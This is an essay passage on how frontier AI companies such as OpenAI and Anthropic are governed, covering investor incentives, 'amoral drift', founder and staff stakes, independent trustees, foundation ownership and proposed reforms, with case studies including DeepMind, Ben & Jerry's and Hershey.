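Compensation stops working once the harm exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose a developer worth $1.5 trillion could earn an extra $50 billion by releasing a model early, with a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs the world $20 trillion. The expected harm is $200 billion, but shareholders can't lose more than the value of their shares, so their expected loss is only $15 billion and their expected net gain is $35 billion. Leaving aside what customers gain, the world is about $150 billion worse off in expectation. In the worst scenarios for AGI, there might also be no survivors to bring a lawsuit.

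Regulation could fill this gap. But according to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic's founders believed in 2023 that AI companies did not yet face the kinds of laws and norms that limit other powerful technologies, and they designed the Trust partly for that reason.

Outsiders can also lose money even if no disaster occurs. The Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy’s Financing Web* (2026) notes that people who own no AI stocks still bear some of the risk of an AI downturn.

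However, delay can also hurt outsiders, such as patients waiting for a drug that a model might help design. Directors therefore have reason to give outsiders' interests a lot of weight, but not to assume that slower is always better.

### Do investors always want speed?

Many investors would lose heavily from an AI disaster. A pension fund that owns shares in nearly every large company has far more money outside Anthropic than in it, so it might prefer a six-month delay to a small chance of wrecking the rest of its portfolio.

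But a fund with that preference has little reason to act on it. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used the example of an ordinary takeover to explain why, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter of the Harvard Law Review's 2025 survey of AI law, applies their theory to OpenAI and Anthropic. A bidder that plans to cut a company's safety work might offer shareholders $10 a share more than the market price. A shareholder with 1,000 shares might be willing to give up $50,000 to prevent the cut if the decision were hers alone. But she has perhaps a one in a thousand chance of deciding the outcome, so her concern counts for only $50 against a gain of $10,000, and she would sell, as would everyone else in her position.

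Directors can anticipate this, so those who want to keep their jobs cut the safety work themselves before a bidder appears. Hart and Zingales call the result "amoral drift", and it can happen even when most shareholders would rather avoid it.

Venture capital funds may want more risk in the first place. They invest in many start-ups hoping for one or two enormous successes, so a strategy that usually fails but occasionally pays a hundredfold can suit them.

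So the claim that investors want speed fits some investors but is too simple for others. The takeover version of the problem also hardly applies to OpenAI or Anthropic at present. Nobody can win control of either board by buying shares on the open market, because OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's founders and Trust hold the votes that control them.

### What Google did with full control of DeepMind

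Google bought the London AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014. Tallarita (2024) recalls in *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose* that DeepMind agreed to the sale on condition that an independent ethics board would oversee its work on AGI.

DeepMind's managers wanted more protection than that. They negotiated with Google for years for an independent legal structure, and one idea was to adopt a legal form that nonprofits use. They reasoned that no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had called off the talks that year. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group.

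DeepMind had little to bargain with because Google was entitled to DeepMind's profits, could choose its leaders, owned its models and supplied its computers. OpenAI won looser terms from Microsoft by bringing in Oracle, SoftBank and Amazon, but DeepMind couldn't look for another investor without Google's permission, so its staff could only try to persuade Google or leave.

Google's refusal is good evidence that an investor with full control will want to keep it, but much weaker evidence that such an investor will release dangerous models. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Google had a comparable chatbot, LaMDA, but had opened it only to limited testing. Google had a very profitable search business to protect and more to lose than OpenAI from an embarrassing product. It moved much faster after ChatGPT succeeded, which suggests competition affected its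 timing at least as much as ownership did.

### Power that passes to founders and staff

When a company reduces investors' voting power, it increases someone else's. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders' extra votes were meant to help insulate them from outside shareholders. The founders still have a financial interest in the share price. At the listing price, each founder's stock was worth about $20 billion, so a 10% fall would cost each of them about $2 billion.

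Even a founder with $20 billion, who may not care much about losing a tenth of it, can want speed for reasons unrelated to money. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic presents AI that improves AI as the core of its business plan in its prospectus, and claims that rivals will beat it otherwise. He also takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic won't slow down unless the whole industry does. In February 2026, Anthropic had already relaxed its policy of pausing work on a model it considered dangerous, a change that didn't require Amazon or Google to have a vote. According to a press report that Fried and Reiter cite, Anthropic would no longer pause if a competitor had released a comparable or better model.

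Staff have financial stakes as well. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls employees and suppliers "superstakeholders" if they own a large claim on future profits and the company can't do without them. Unlike ordinary shareholders, who can only sell or complain, superstakeholders can stop work.

Start-ups create superstakeholders because they don't earn enough to match large companies' salaries in cash, and banks are reluctant to lend to them. An engineer paid only a salary would usually prefer a stable employer, but shares give the engineer a reason to accept more risk. OpenAI's valuation in employee share sales rose from $29 billion to $80 billion in about a year, which nearly tripled the value of an engineer's existing shares.

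The theory fits the crisis of November 2023, when staff and Microsoft together got Altman reinstated, but the chapter acknowledges that it can only speculate about people's motives. Employees may have signed the letter out of loyalty, or because colleagues were signing. The theory also assumes a private company whose staff can rarely sell their shares. Anthropic is now listed, and an engineer who has sold most of her shares has less to gain financially from the next release, but she can also afford to resign in protest.

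Founders and staff may still be better custodians than investors, given their knowledge and their commitment to the mission. But the original argument was for control by people with *no* financial stake, so it does not support a structure in which the founders each own billions of dollars of stock.

### Guardians who answer to no one

Trustees without shares fit the argument better. People usually worry that these trustees will do too little, because the company needs investors' money and the trustees cannot replace it. Fried and Reiter add that trustees may also do too much, and may harm their own cause as well as the investors.

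Their main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to a board on which self-appointed independent directors could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. The arrangement worked quietly for about two decades. In July 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli partner's licence. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and seven US states sold almost $1 billion of Unilever securities from their pension funds. In 2022 Unilever permanently gave the Israeli partner the right to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, the opposite of what the directors wanted.

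*Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Unilever's market value fell by $20 billion to $26 billion in the months after the announcement. That figure overstates the damage the directors did. Unilever's shares also dropped sharply in January 2022 because investors disliked its attempt to buy a large consumer healthcare business. Fried served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper discusses.

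Fried and Reiter treat Altman's dismissal as another case of guardians defeating their own purpose, because he returned and the most safety-minded researchers later left. This case is weaker because, as Stokel-Walker notes, an independent review found that the board acted over a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety. If so, the directors failed to remove a chief executive they distrusted, which is different from making AI less safe. The argument also rests on only two cases, and nobody would hear about guardians who quietly prevented a bad decision.

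Fried and Reiter's argument about accountability is better. They prefer Anthropic's Trust to OpenAI's arrangement because a large enough majority of stockholders can end the Trust, so the trustees "can't go too far", as Fried put it to Gioino. He doesn't expect stockholders to end it when humanity is really in danger. But stockholders would have to agree that the danger was real, and the hard cases are those in which trustees see a danger that others don't. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that an override meant to restrain reckless trustees could also restrain trustees who recognize a danger before others do. They also wrote before the founders received their special share, which makes outside investors less likely to override the trustees on their own.

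OpenAI's investors have a much weaker power over its guardians. The company's certificate, which Fried and Reiter quote, lets holders of two-thirds of the votes outside the Foundation remove up to a third of the company's directors in any 12 months. The Foundation then appoints the replacements, so investors would gain very little from removing directors.

Morley and colleagues, who designed Anthropic's Trust, argue that it balances independence with accountability. The trustees choose their own successors, as many hospital boards do, but they must be reappointed each year and can be sued.

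The trustees are accountable almost entirely to the company and its stockholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that stockholders might sue trustees who cost them money but would be unlikely to sue trustees who allowed the release of a profitable but unsafe model. Nobody outside the company has a right to complain that the trustees are doing too little. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that choosing five people for such a role is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

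### Companies that foundations control

Foundations control many successful companies in northern Europe, so there is better evidence on whether a business can prosper without investors in charge. Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen's *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021) examines 113 Danish foundation-owned companies between 2003 and 2008. Earlier research had found that such companies were about as profitable as ordinary ones, so Hansmann and Thomsen compared them with each other by how separate each foundation's board was from the company's managers. Companies with more separation did better financially. The study can't prove that separation caused this, since well-run companies may also be more willing to accept outside oversight.

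OpenAI does badly on this measure because most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for people in that position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The Foundation began to address the problem in September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano, a former Anthropic trustee, as a director. Like Zico Kolter, he is not a director of the company, though he attends its board as an observer without a vote.

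Anthropic's trustees have more distance from management. But other research suggests that foundation directors do best when they think of themselves as the company's owners, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that trustees with one-year terms are unlikely to think this way.

This kind of control can cost investors money, as a study of the chocolate maker Hershey shows. A trust that funds a school holds about 80% of Hershey's votes. In July 2002 the trustees announced a plan to sell the company, and the shares rose from $62.50 to $78.30. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court to protect the local community and won a temporary order against the sale. The trustees dropped the plan, and the shares fell to $65. After adjusting for movements in the wider market, Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff (2008) attributed a rise of over 25% to the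 announcement and a fall of nearly 12% to the cancellation. They estimated that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion. Their figures don't include whatever the town gained by keeping the company.

These studies measure profits and share prices, so they show that a company can do well commercially under a foundation, but not that the foundation will give up profits when the public needs it to. Fried and Reiter explain that the Hershey trust needs Hershey's money to run a school, and the foundation that controls the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk needs that company's money for medical research, so both want much the same thing as other shareholders. OpenAI's Foundation also wants money for its grants, but its mission could require it to stop the company's most profitable product.

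Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia have owners with broader purposes than profit, and no outside investors to satisfy. A developer could copy them only if it could do without investors' money, and OpenAI created its capped-profit company because it needed that money.

### What reformers propose

Tallarita, a professor at Harvard Law School, agrees that a developer should protect its board from investors but thinks this is not enough, because someone also has to hold the board to the company's mission. Tallarita wants AI companies to publish what a listed company would, including their ownership, executive pay, deals with insiders and major contracts. Anthropic's listing showed that such disclosure can be useful but incomplete, since the company blacked out terms such as Google's revenue targets. At OpenAI, disclosure could settle whether Microsoft has to stop using a model that OpenAI withdraws,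 but it would not reveal informal pressure.

He also wants to give outsiders both the power to enforce a company's mission and a reason to do so. He quotes James Madison's advice on government, that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". Matteo Gatti, reviewing an earlier article by Tallarita in Jotwell, an online law journal, lists ways to do this, such as letting affected groups sue or appoint directors with a veto over sensitive decisions. Gatti worries about who would negotiate for the public, since companies and investors pay the lawyers who write the contracts.

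OpenAI's restructuring is the best example of outsiders making a difference. The April 2025 letter *Not For Private Gain*, whose signatories included former OpenAI employees, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the original plan, under which OpenAI's nonprofit would have given up control. It argued that the nonprofit had a legal duty to put its charitable mission first, that the attorneys general could enforce this duty for the public, and that the plan would remove both protections. A month later OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. According to Fried and Reiter, the company told staff it had changed its mind after talking to civic leaders and the two attorneys general's offices. The letter may have helped, but the attorneys general had the power to object, because OpenAI began as a charity. Anthropic did not, and no official has the same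 authority over its Trust.

Other proposals would limit what a developer can promise its investors. Tallarita considers a contract that forbids the developer to license its technology to for-profit companies or to give executives stock options. The licensing ban would have prevented Microsoft from getting OpenAI's weights, and would probably have deterred it from investing. He concludes that no serious competitor could operate under many such rules, and that no contract can specify in advance which chief executive to hire or when to dismiss one.

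A narrower limit might be easier to accept. A developer could refuse any funding or supply contract that penalises it for a safety halt. For example, if Anthropic stopped selling a model for four months on safety grounds, it would still lose those sales, but Google's revenue deadlines would move back by four months and Broadcom could not reduce later deliveries because of the loss. Investors would want someone independent to confirm that the halt was really about safety.

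*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests changing people's financial incentives instead. A company could give staff more shares after three years if it had met its safety goals, and fewer if it hadn't. An outside body would have to measure the results, because a board that had drifted from its mission could choose easy goals. Three years may also be too short, because harm from today's research might appear much later.

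The chapter also discusses bonds that the company repays only if it misses its social goals. If a developer sold $5 billion of these bonds, meeting the goals would save its shareholders $5 billion, so even selfish investors would have a reason to care about the goals. But the buyers would be giving their money away whenever the company met its goals, and few people can do that on the scale that frontier AI requires.

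| Proposal | Channel it would narrow or close | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Publish major contracts | None by itself, but it would expose licences, supply terms and conditions on money | Informal pressure |
| Let outsiders enforce the mission | Votes and board seats, since a careless board could face a lawsuit | Licences already granted, and dependence on suppliers |
| Forbid licences of the weights | Model licences | Supply of computing power, and the need for new funding |
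| Exempt safety halts from penalties | Conditions on money, and part of the supply channel | Lost sales, and investors' freedom not to fund the next round |
| Tie pay and debt to safety | Claims on profits | Licences, supply and informal pressure |

None of these measures would help much if only one developer adopted them. Fried and Reiter expect companies without guardians to rush into whatever profitable business a guarded company gives up. A company that made strict, binding commitments would also raise less money than rivals with vaguer ones, as Tallarita argued in the article that Jotwell reviewed.

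Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* (2026) would avoid this by putting AI in general under purpose trusts, which run an organisation for a stated aim instead of for owners. Different trusts could pursue different aims. The proposal would remove investors' control altogether, but someone would still have to choose the trustees.

Tallarita proposes government control like that used for nuclear material and dangerous pathogens. Such rules could override a licence, a supply contract and a founder's vote at once, and they would also bind a developer's rivals. But they would replace the need to trust developers with a need to trust the government, which in 2026 both halted Anthropic's latest models and pressed the company to drop its limits on military uses of Claude.
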